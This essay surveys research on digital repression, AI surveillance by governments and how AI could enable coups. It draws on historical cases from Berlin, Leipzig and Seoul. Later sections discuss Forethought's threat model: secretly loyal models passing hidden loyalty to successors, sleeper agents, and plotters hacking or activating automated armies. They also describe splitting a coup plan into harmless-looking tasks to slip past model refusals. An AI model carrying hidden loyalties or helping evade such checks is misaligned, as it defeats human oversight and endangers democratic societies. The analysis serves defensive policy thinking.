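A one-unit increase in the digital repression index, slightly more than one standard deviation, reduced the chance of any anti-government protest in the following year by four to six percentage points. The average chance was 58%, so this is a modest effect. The main example is Cambodia. After a disputed election in 2013, its government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed some internet cafes, set up a "Cyber War Team" to watch for online opposition and gave itself more power over telecommunications companies. The number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. The government had also used a great deal of ordinary force, so it is hard to know how much the digital measures contributed.

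Frantz and colleagues also found that when a regime's digital repression increased, torture and political killings increased as well. They think digital tools help the authorities decide whom to attack. In Egypt, for example, the government reportedly used spyware to read critics' messages and track their movements, then arrested at least 33 of them. Frantz and colleagues cite similar research by Anita Gohdes, who found that the Syrian government's violence was more targeted when it could monitor the internet.

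This fits poorly with Dragu and Lupu's suggestion that technology might partly explain the worldwide decline in torture and killings. They reasoned that governments use the worst violence mostly against movements they have failed to prevent. Both accounts could still be partly right. A government that stops people from organising has fewer protests to put down by force, but it may imprison and torture more of those it identifies as organisers. The total number of victims could fall while the danger to any individual activist rose.

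The evidence on how long regimes last is much weaker. Forty-one of the dictatorships collapsed during the period, a risk of 3.7% a year. Regimes that scored one unit higher on the index had a risk about 1.3 percentage points lower. Frantz and colleagues call this effect small, but it would cut the risk by about a third, lowering the chance of collapse over ten years from about 31% to 22%.

The estimate isn't reliable. Two other common statistical methods found no significant relationship, and comparing each regime with itself over time showed an effect that was close to zero and statistically insignificant. Comparing a regime with itself is the better test of whether digital repression causes regimes to last, because China differs from a short-lived government in Madagascar in many ways besides its internet policy. But a sample with only 41 collapses could easily miss a moderate effect, so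 the study doesn't show that digital repression is useless to dictators either.

*The Digital Dictators* (2020), a Foreign Affairs essay by the same three political scientists, makes bolder claims for a general audience. Its subtitle is "How Technology Strengthens Autocracy", and it describes new methods of control that "in many ways rival, if not improve on, the Stasi's tactics". Even if that is true, the Stasi's tactics did not save East Germany's government. According to the essay, as quoted by Democracy Digest, the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 years since then.

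That change may have little to do with technology. Frantz and colleagues report that coups ended about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000 but only about 9% of those that fell from 2001 to 2017. If dictatorships are lasting longer because soldiers overthrow them less often, the spread of the internet at the same time may be mostly a coincidence. The essay's main claim is plausible, but it goes well beyond what its authors' statistical tests could establish.

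Studies of digital repression focus on protest because it has become a more common cause of collapse in authoritarian regimes than coups. *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* (Yoo and Moon, 2025) objects that this research has paid too little attention to rivals within the elite, since regime insiders have removed most authoritarian leaders. The two claims are compatible, because a coup can replace a dictator without ending the dictatorship. Software that prevents protests may do little to reassure a ruler who fears his own generals.

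### The internet before and after a protest starts

Several studies have looked at internet access in general rather than at government censorship or monitoring. The political scientists Nils Weidmann and Espen Geelmuyden Rød found that protest is less common in autocracies where the internet is more widely available, but that digital tools help a protest once it has begun, according to the University of Konstanz's *Dictators’ love-hate relationship with digital communication technology*. The internet also makes protests more likely to continue and spread to other places, according to a note on their book from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo.

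This is roughly what one would expect if Dragu and Lupu are right to treat prevention separately from a movement's later success. The internet could help a government in most years and then make a single bad week much worse.

Kris Ruijgrok found a different pattern in a comparison of whole countries between 1990 and 2013, where more internet use went with more protest under authoritarian rule. Weidmann and Rød compared cities, and only between 2005 and 2012. The results may differ partly because governments took time to learn how to use the new technology, so activists would have had most of the benefit in the early years.

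Rød and Weidmann (2015), in *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, also asked which autocracies adopted the internet. The regimes that most wanted to prevent independent public debate were more likely to introduce and expand it, which fits the prediction that dictators welcome technologies they expect to control. But the internet had no effect on whether these countries moved towards democracy, so it did not bring the political opening that many people hoped for in the 1990s.

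Some digital repression fails badly. After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, it repeatedly cut off the internet and blocked Facebook to stop protesters from coordinating. Fulcrum's *When Digital Repression Backfires* describes how the blackouts increased resentment and pushed the opposition towards encrypted apps and the Starlink satellite service. Four years into the civil war that followed the coup, the army still did not control the country. Shutdowns also cut off messages that the police might otherwise have read, so the most digitally repressive governments are not necessarily the best informed.

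### What nobody has tested

None of this research shows whether digital tools turn democracies into dictatorships. Beraja and colleagues studied a country that was a dictatorship throughout, as did Xu, and Frantz and colleagues' tests of protest, violence and survival all begin with existing dictatorships.

Lucaccini (2025), in *Digital Authoritarianism*, compared different kinds of government and found that closed regimes rely mainly on surveillance, social media manipulation and internet shutdowns. Democracies have a greater capacity for digital repression but mostly do not use it. Under illiberal leaders, however, they use it much as autocracies do.

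This is a reason to worry about who wins elections, but it doesn't show that the tools caused the illiberalism. A prime minister who already wants to weaken the courts may buy spyware for the same reason. To test whether the tools themselves do harm, researchers would have to compare democracies that acquired them with similar ones that didn't, and see which broke down. Good evidence could take a long time to arrive, because few democracies break down in any decade and the leaders most eager to buy the tools may also be the most dangerous without them.

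*How Authoritarianism Transforms* (Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues, 2023) argues that technology is not an independent cause of political change. Its effects depend on what a ruler is trying to do with it, so researchers who start with the technology, as many do, should start with the ruler's aims instead. The article is about dictators, who always want to know about threats and to influence what people do and believe. The same approach would help in studying democracies, where the effects of a database of phone records depend on whether the leader would accept losing an election.

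The available measures are also poorly suited to studying AI. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* combines eight variables, including arrests for political posts and the spread of false information by governments and parties. Like the index Frantz and colleagues built, it covers what governments do online but not whether people or software do it. If a ministry replaced 1,000 censors with a language model and removed the same posts as before, the country's score should not change, although the ministry's costs might fall sharply.

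AI agents are newer than nearly all of this evidence. Frantz and colleagues' data end in 2017, and Beraja and colleagues' end in 2020. In Dragu and Lupu's model, a government that uses repression has to pay the people who carry it out and put up with those who do it badly. Agents that took over some of that work could reduce both burdens a lot. Agents could also help a small opposition group write leaflets in six languages or plan a march.

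In the table, the regime is in more danger if agents reduce both sides' costs from 4 to 2, but much safer if they reduce them from 2 to 0.5. Nobody has measured where a real country falls on that scale, so the result is hard to guess. A government that gave its police the best models and kept them from everyone else would be closer to the one-sided case, in which every improvement makes the regime safer.

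Researchers could study this as Xu studied the Golden Shield, by comparing places where the police adopt agents early with places where they adopt them late. They would need to know what each police force bought and when. Beraja and colleagues got this kind of information from a database of government contracts kept by China's Ministry of Finance, but a government that didn't want its police studied could stop publishing its contracts.

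## AI in the hands of elected governments

An elected leader who wanted to escape democratic limits could use AI against opponents while still holding elections. Critics describe a path with five steps:

1. The government joins databases that agencies and companies used to keep apart.
2. Software identifies people in the combined records and ranks them.
3. Officials enforce the law mainly against people the government dislikes.
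4. Other critics notice and fall silent.
5. Elections become less fair, because the opposition can no longer speak or organise freely.

The first two steps are well documented in several democracies. There is some evidence for the third and fourth in the United States, though AI's role in them is unclear. There is very little evidence for the fifth anywhere.

### Joining the records

In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "information silos", requiring agencies to give designated federal officials access to all unclassified records, including data from state programmes that receive federal money. The stated aim was to find waste and fraud, which is reasonable, since an agency that pays pensions needs to know who has died.

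Immigration enforcement soon became one of the main uses of joined data. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS. The system was meant to help ICE choose whom to arrest, track who had left the country and manage cases through to deportation. ICE listed violent criminals, gang members and people who had overstayed visas as its priorities. Palantir says its customers control their own data and decide how to use it.

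That August the tax authority gave ICE the addresses of about 47,000 people. Congress had made tax records more confidential in 1976, after Richard Nixon tried to use them against his enemies. A federal judge suspended the arrangement in November 2025 as probably unlawful, and litigation continued.

The government can also buy data. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar information from brokers, who collect it from phone apps. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) notes that Congress has set no clear limits on what the government may do with commercially available data. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require a warrant for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

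Combining data can also reveal who owns an anonymous account. Someone who once used X to log in to a delivery service has linked that account to a name and perhaps a home address. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, the journalist James Ball (2026) imagines federal agents using such links before a protest. In his scenario, the FBI also runs hundreds of AI personas that join activists' private chat groups, and the police know whom to arrest before anyone reaches the street. Ball argues that existing language models could do this work.

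### Six systems in six countries

Sania and colleagues made the broadest comparison of such systems, covering both democracies and dictatorships. They followed six systems through ten stages, from the original idea and procurement to testing, safeguards and current use. They looked for features that could help a government coerce people, avoid accountability or act preemptively against opponents.

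| System | Country | Official purpose | Feature that could help repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Finding vehicles linked to crime | Police and private owners share data with little oversight |
| Face-recognition vans | Britain | Finding suspects | Officers largely decide for themselves when use is proportionate |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud | In testing, it wrongly flagged foreigners more often |
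| Lavender | Israel | Identifying militants in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Policing in Xinjiang | It combines medical, location and communications data on Uyghurs |
| Sfera | Russia | Paying fares on the Moscow metro | Police use it to find protesters |

Sania and colleagues expected these features to differ sharply between democracies and dictatorships, but they found no clear pattern by type of regime. The features also didn't depend on very advanced AI. In Xinjiang, sophisticated cameras collected the data, but fairly simple rules determined whom the police detained.

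Sfera is the clearest example of how a system that identifies people can be used to repress them. The city introduced it as a convenience for passengers. In 2022 the police used it to detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. Past protesters also reported that police arrested them before major holidays, when they had not yet done anything.

But Russia was already an autocracy, and systems that share a feature don't necessarily carry the same risk. Amsterdam abandoned SlimmeCheck, while the Chinese system helped put large numbers of people in detention camps. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable repression and left those that might prevent it for later research, so their comparison can't show how well democratic safeguards work. They also chose systems with enough public documentation in English and had no comparison group of harmless ones, so their six cases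 can show that something happens, but not how often. Lavender fits the comparison especially poorly. It selected targets in a war among people who could not vote in Israeli elections, so it is little evidence of how a government treats its own voters.

### Cameras with many owners

The most original finding is about systems that no single organization runs. Flock cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads each number plate and records the time and place. The company has cameras in more than 6,000 American cities, according to Sania and colleagues. Police forces own some, and businesses and homeowners' associations own others.

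Police can search a large part of the camera network at once, even though many different people own the cameras. An overbearing president may therefore need only one willing officer, not the cooperation of thousands of owners. In 2025 a police officer in Texas searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests.

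Nobody is clearly responsible for stopping this. Officers must enter a reason for each search, but Sania and colleagues found that many reasons were too vague to audit and that Flock could not detect abuse by its users. Flock says its customers own their data and decide whom to share it with, and that the cameras help solve crimes. Both points may be true, but if every customer decides separately, nobody can judge what the whole network allows.

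Licence plate data also provides a documented case of a failed legal check. Several states restrict the sharing of this data with federal immigration agents. Federal agents got around these laws by informally asking local officers to run searches for them. An Illinois audit in August 2025 found that Flock itself had given US Customs and Border Protection access to cameras in the state, against state law. The company then paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies. The audit repaired some of the damage, but federal agents had already used the data.

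### Selective enforcement and silence

The best American evidence for the third and fourth steps concerns foreign students and academics. US officials told Axios in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student-visa holders for signs of support for Hamas. Later that month, federal agents arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student who had co-written an article criticising her university's response to the war in Gaza, and held her for about six weeks.

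The government argued that a visa is a privilege and that it could revoke the visas of people whose conduct harmed foreign policy. Professors' associations sued. At the trial, noncitizen academics described giving up protests, foreign travel and an article critical of the government. In September 2025 the judge, William Young, found that officials had set out to chill such speech, in violation of the First Amendment.

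It's less clear how much AI had to do with it. An official testified that analysts had looked at more than 5,000 names and written reports on 100 to 200 of them, and that most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that lists critics of Israel. A government that already has such a list has little need for software to find its critics. AI would matter more if officials wanted to review millions of people, most of whom weren't on any existing list.

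### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The argument over domestic surveillance has also involved Anthropic, which makes some of the leading AI models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputes. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use its Claude models for purposes including foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

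In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. The government could already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to act lawfully would still permit much of what he feared.

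The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had already said on social media that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, as ClickOrlando's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026) reports. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that existing law and policy made further restrictions unnecessary. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic that no supplier would ever have a veto over his department. A serious democratic argument for this position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company.

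The legal scholar Michael Dorf, writing in Verdict, thinks that mass surveillance may already violate the Constitution but that Anthropic had good reason to want the limits in its contract. He is probably right, since a constitutional case can take years, and people who don't know the government is watching them are unlikely to bring one.

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She doubted that officials feared sabotage. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to invoke a law that would have treated Claude as essential to national security, and the Pentagon kept negotiating for a contract after the ban.

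A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different conclusion in September about a parallel designation under another law. The judges voted two to one, finding enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). They also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

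None of this shows that the Pentagon used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. If Lin is right, the episode is better evidence for the third step, because the government used its buying power to punish a critic without needing AI.

The dispute also shows how little a supplier can do to restrain a government. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contracts, and the company could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the limits by technical means. The Pentagon also had another supplier in OpenAI, whose first agreement didn't explicitly rule out the use of purchased data. After public criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for changes, and Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reports that the two sides strengthened the terms. Public pressure had some effect, but a later government could renegotiate. The Cato Institute,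 a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress should set the limits, and Lin had said in an earlier ruling that setting them was not her court's role in that case.

### Why surveillance has not ended democracies so far

Democracies have abused surveillance for decades without turning into dictatorships. Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI secretly spied on and disrupted civil-rights groups and other political movements under a programme called COINTELPRO. The FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms, then sent him an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. In 1971 burglars stole files from an FBI office and gave them to newspapers. A Senate investigation followed, and in 1978 Congress required a special court's warrant for foreign-intelligence wiretaps within the United States.

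Similarly, in 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law did not authorise this, and Congress ended the bulk collection the following month. In both cases the press exposed a secret programme, and the other branches of government then restricted it.

Ball, who reported on Snowden's documents for *The Guardian*, offers a less comforting explanation of why the NSA's programme did so little damage. The agency had far more data than it could analyse. When Congress asked for successes, it could point to little more than a single $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. London is full of cameras, but nobody watches most of the recordings. If Ball is right, the state's inability to read what it collected protected some of people's freedom, and AI removes that protection.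 Congress may also find it harder to give up a programme that works.

Amsterdam's safeguards stopped SlimmeCheck, a system for reviewing welfare applications, before it did much harm. City officials tested it in a pilot, brought in outside evaluators and compared it with the existing review process. It performed worse, and after a series of bias audits they dropped it. Sania and colleagues point out that the figures made it easier for officials to change course without embarrassment. But the city wanted a fair system and gained no power over its opponents from an unfair one. A leader who wanted a tool to use against critics would have little reason to commission such a test or publish the results.

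Courts may also be reluctant to intervene when a government cites national security. In April 2026 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic while the case continued. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of a court managing how the military obtained AI during a war.

The stronger objection to relying on checks is that a backsliding government weakens them first. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews federal counter-terrorism surveillance. That left the board without enough members to do most of its work. Trump signed the executive order on information silos less than two months later.

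### An election under surveillance

Poland shows how the whole path might look, although its case involved spyware, not AI. The nationalist Law and Justice party won power in 2015 and took control of the constitutional court by the end of 2016. In 2017 the state's anti-corruption agency bought Pegasus, an Israeli program that can copy everything on a phone. During the 2019 election campaign, someone used it to hack the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the main opposition party's campaign. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab counted 33 intrusions in six months. State television broadcast doctored versions of his text messages.

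Law and Justice won that election. A commission of the Polish Senate, where the opposition had a majority, concluded in 2023 that the vote had not been fair. Nobody can say whether the spyware changed the result, because the government also benefited from state television and popular welfare payments. In October 2023, opposition parties won enough seats to form a government, so the surveillance did not stop voters from removing Law and Justice.

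The order of events in Poland suggests that weakened courts did more than the technology to make the abuse possible. With stronger checks, the agency might have bought the same program and used it only on criminals. But the spying was also small in scale. The justice minister in the next government reported that the authorities had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Each phone held years of messages, which someone had to read to find anything useful. If a government could obtain the messages of every opposition candidate and local organiser in the country, it could use current language models to read them all.

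## Whether AI frees a ruler from needing other people

No ruler has ever governed alone. Soldiers have to turn up, officials have to pass on orders, and workers have to keep the electricity running. If enough of them refuse at once, a government can fall, or an attempt to seize power can fail. A language model might read every message on an opposition's phones, but people still have to make the arrests. Some researchers fear that AI could eventually do all of this work and carry out every order.

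### The people a ruler depends on

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues use "winning coalition" for the people whose support a ruler needs, and "selectorate" for the larger group from which the ruler picks them. Suppose a dictator needs 1,000 officers and officials and could choose them from 100,000. If a rival replaces him, each of the 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of a place in the new coalition, so they have good reason to stay loyal, and he can keep them happy with private rewards. A democratic leader needs millions of voters and can't afford to bribe them one by one, so the leader has to offer schools, roads and other things that benefit everyone. By this reasoning, a ruler who needed only ten technicians would have even less reason to treat the public well than one who needed 1,000 officers.

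Relying on a few armed supporters is also dangerous because soldiers who are strong enough to crush a rebellion can overthrow the ruler, as Milan Svolik points out in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). In his data on dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, insiders removed about two-thirds.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains how soldiers choose sides in a coup. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, summarises the theory in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the army is with them. If nobody contradicts them, the claim can become true. A tenth of the army might succeed even if most of the other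 soldiers prefer the old government, as long as those soldiers don't know that they share this preference.

### Berlin, 1920

The Kapp Putsch began when the German government tried to disband the Freikorps, volunteer units made up largely of former soldiers. According to Schneider's *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (2021), General Walther von Lüttwitz sent one of these units, about 5,000 men, towards Berlin on the night of 12 March 1920. The defence minister asked the army's commanders there to protect the government, and they refused. Most of the ministers fled, and Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor.

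Social Democratic leaders and the trade unions called a general strike, and 12 million people joined it. The strike stopped trains, post, telephone calls and newspapers. By 15 March Berlin had no electricity, gas or running water, according to German History in Documents and Images. Most civil servants outside the eastern provinces refused to work for Kapp, and the central bank would not hand over his soldiers' pay. When the unions turned down his offer of a share in his government, Kapp threatened to have strike leaders and pickets shot, and his soldiers fired on crowds in several places. He gave up after five days.

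Refusal to cooperate saved the republic, but the garrison commanders' refusal to fight the putschists had also put it in danger. The success didn't last, as the government broke most of its promises to the unions. Schneider thinks it would have been unrealistic to expect a similar strike against Hitler in 1933, partly because the labour movement was bitterly divided and unemployment was so high. A strike also puts pressure on a ruler only if he needs the strikers' work.

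### Leipzig, 1989

Neither the Stasi's files nor the armed men sent to Leipzig saved East Germany's government. For the demonstration there on 9 October, the authorities assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers, Stasi troops and factory militiamen. According to Hertle's *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*, they planned to keep people from gathering and, if that failed, to split the march, surround each part and arrest the ringleaders.

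Five militia companies turned out at only 40% to 58% of their strength, because the rest of their men had stayed at home or joined the other side. But Hertle gives more weight to the size of the crowd. When more than 70,000 people appeared, the police chief got the interior minister's approval to have his men only defend themselves. The Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* instead credits the acting local party secretary, who could not reach the country's leader, Erich Honecker, by telephone and cancelled the operation on his own authority. The police chief and the party secretary may both have given such an order. Egon Krenz, a senior party leader in Berlin, called back with his answer only after the march had passed the place where the police were supposed to stop it.

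Honecker lost office nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened within a month of the march.

### Seoul, 2024

At 10.27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition party, which controlled the National Assembly, of working with North Korean communists. Under the constitution, a majority of the Assembly could revoke martial law, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* explains. Yoon therefore had to keep Assembly members from voting.

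Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the army's special forces, sent troops to the Assembly. According to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024), he then disobeyed an order to remove the members by force, which he judged clearly illegal. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* reports that the deputy head of the intelligence service did not carry out Yoon's order, given by phone, to help arrest the people on a list. It also reports that a lieutenant colonel at the Assembly did little to obey an order to clear the building and disperse the crowd. Other soldiers, sent to the election commission to secure its servers, stalled by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store, according to The Korea Times (2024).

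Meanwhile, citizens and politicians barricaded the entrances to the Assembly. Its members voted 190 to 0 to revoke martial law within two and a half hours of Yoon's speech, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year prison sentence for Yoon, who was still appealing a life sentence for rebellion (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*).

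Some of these accounts come from people who wanted to look good after the attempt had failed. Kwak, for example, had sent the troops in, and he told his story three days later on an opposition politician's YouTube channel. But the soldiers didn't shoot at anyone and took nothing from the election commission, which fits the claim that many were holding back. Semafor's *South Korea’s military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) reports that they may have done so out of self-interest, because they remembered the prosecutions after earlier coups, and fear of prison wouldn't restrain a robot.

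### How AI could replace the helpers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how a person or small group could seize power by using AI for work that once needed many people. It concerns AI that is better than the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. Davidson and his co-authors identify three things that would make such a coup more likely.

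AI systems could be openly designed to serve one leader. A president might argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and a government rushing to match a rival's army might agree. If the designers told the robots to follow both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority, the robots might carry out an illegal order.

The head of an AI company might also tell the systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, one of which might eventually run an army's drones. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aim until a chosen moment. In 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to detect, but expected detection to become much harder.

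Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. High training costs might leave only one or two leading developers, and a developer that had automated its own research would need few employees. A president or chief executive might then have the equivalent of millions of expert advisers while everyone else had much weaker AI systems.

Someone could seize power with an automated army by ordering the machines to take the capital, activating a loyalty secretly built into the machines, or hacking into them. A group without an army could build one, perhaps by using a company's robots to make thousands of small drones before the government noticed. Keeping this secret would be almost impossible if human workers had to make the drones.

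An elected leader might not need robots, because he could replace officials who object to his orders, target opponents with laws the state had never had enough staff to enforce, and use AI to plan each step. Forethought adds that a state which raised most of its money by taxing AI companies would depend less on its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments do. That would weaken the public's bargaining power even if elections continued.

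We can't tell from these scenarios how likely such a coup is. Many also assume that somebody can make the machines reliably loyal. If the machines had aims of their own, the plotter might soon lose control of the coup.

### Which refusals would have disappeared

Obedient machines would have made the most difference in Seoul. The Assembly needed votes from 151 of its 300 members to revoke martial law. If machines had kept away just 40 of the 190 members who voted to revoke it, the vote would have failed. Yoon lacked a few hundred people who would obey him for a couple of hours, a much smaller shortfall than Kapp's.

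In Leipzig, machines could have replaced the missing militiamen, but somebody would still have had to decide whether to use them against 70,000 people. The police chief, the minister and the party secretary all had a chance to hold back. Automation would have removed that chance only if it had replaced them too. On 8 October Honecker had ordered officials to prevent further unrest from the outset, and a system that carried out this order literally would not have waited for a return call from Berlin.

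Kapp's problem was harder, because he needed an entire economy. Some of the strikers' work has since disappeared, because automatic exchanges now connect telephone calls and newspapers can appear online without a printer. AI agents could plausibly do much of the work that his clerks and bankers refused to do. But a modern Kapp would still need people to repair power lines, run waterworks and drive most of the trains. Until robots can do this work cheaply, a general strike remains a serious threat.

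Building military robots to do nothing when they can't tell who is lawfully in charge seems prudent, but could help a coup succeed. In the AXRP interview, Davidson points out that if 10% of an automated force were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing, the 10% could win. This is close to what happened when Kapp's 5,000 men marched into Berlin and the garrison did nothing.

### Building refusal into the machines

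Forethought proposes safeguards meant to recreate the checks that human helpers provided. Developers would train models to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup or with planting hidden loyalties. Outside auditors would search the models and their training data for hidden aims. Several people would have to review the code used to build a model. Developers would also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that anyone could later check whether someone had altered it.

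Rules for governments would prevent any one person from commanding enough military robots to stage a coup. Armies would buy from several suppliers, so that one compromised company could not control everything. Courts, legislators from all major parties and independent experts would know what the leading AI systems could do. If a capability was too dangerous to publish, several institutions would share access to it.

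If Yoon's soldiers had been robots, a divided command would have mattered a great deal, because it would have given people like Kwak a chance to refuse. Forethought's more tentative proposal, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, would have protected the crowds in Leipzig and Seoul from gunfire. It would have been less useful in Berlin in 1920, because it leaves human rebels to the human army, which refused to fight them.

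It is also hard to say what a machine should do when two authorities both claim to be lawful. Yoon was still the elected president after the Assembly's vote. A robot that deferred to the courts would have had no ruling to follow that night, since the Constitutional Court took four months to decide. But designers can prepare for some conflicts. South Korea's constitution clearly allowed the Assembly to end martial law, so a well-designed system could have recognised the vote and stopped.

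Anyone powerful enough to attempt a coup might be powerful enough to remove the safeguards first. Davidson and his co-authors accept this, but reply that many leaders are opportunists who might never consider seizing power if it didn't look easy. They also argue that some rules are hard for a government to remove alone, since it can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes the second argument look less reassuring, because a government can punish one supplier and turn to another.

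### Supplies, rivals and time

Even an automated army needs fuel, spare parts and someone to fix it. A ruler who had dismissed his soldiers would depend instead on engineers and whoever could change the software. He could pay them extremely well because there would be few of them, but any one of them might be able to disable the army or take it over. Svolik's problem would therefore remain until machines could maintain and supervise themselves.

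A ruler also needs the public's cooperation after the fighting ends. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that had to give way to a more democratic one because so much of society was unhappy with how it ran the country. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who stopped cooperating. That is right, but automation is likely to be uneven. If AI can replace clerks long before it can replace soldiers and electricians, a ruler could still depend on them for a long time. Refusing to cooperate would still work during that period, though fewer people's refusal would matter.

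If rivals have equally good AI, they can use it to find hidden loyalties, defend computer networks and warn people about what a leader is doing. Forethought agrees that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities. The risk therefore depends largely on how far ahead one developer gets and whether it shares its capabilities. A lead of a few months would matter little at today's pace of progress but could be decisive if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

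Institutions might also react in time, as South Korea's did, but South Koreans were responding to a televised announcement and had a simple remedy in their constitution. Gradual backsliding provides no single event to react to, and each step in replacing civil servants with software could look like an efficiency measure.

### What has changed since 2025

When Davidson and his co-authors published their argument in April 2025, the systems they feared were far more advanced than anything available. The gap has since narrowed, though much more in software than in robotics. AI agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading developers. This makes a hidden loyalty easier to imagine, because people review a smaller share of what goes into each new model. But no country has an army that could do without human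 soldiers.

Hacking has changed the debate most. In April 2026 Anthropic decided its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to release to the public. Tests showed that the model could find software flaws and carry out multi-stage attacks by itself. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems first.

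People who worry about coups disagreed about what to make of this. Models like Mythos could let a smaller group disrupt a country's communications at a critical moment, and giving defenders a head start reduces that danger. But it also let one private company decide who could protect themselves first. That is a mild form of the exclusive access that Forethought warned about, even if the company used it responsibly.

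The head start was fairly short, because in June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the general public, with safeguards that diverted some requests to a weaker model. And hacking alone doesn't give anyone control of a country. A group that shut down Seoul's telephone network would still have needed people to hold the Assembly building. Better hacking tools will be more useful to plotters once militaries have many robots to hack.

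Developers' published rules now address the problem more directly. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids them to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, even if Anthropic makes the request. Anthropic compares Claude's refusal to that of the soldiers and officials whom earlier power grabs needed. OpenAI promises in its rules for model behaviour not to let anyone use its models to erode participation in civic life.

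These are real improvements, because the AI models that a would-be dictator could most easily use might now refuse to help him. But Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, not every specialised one, and a company's leaders could train a version without the rule. A plotter could also hide a coup from a model by dividing the work into tasks that look harmless on their own, such as a staffing plan, a map of a parliament building and a draft press release. Forethought therefore recommends that developers keep records of how people use their models and review them for patterns that no single conversation would reveal.

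### Power without a party

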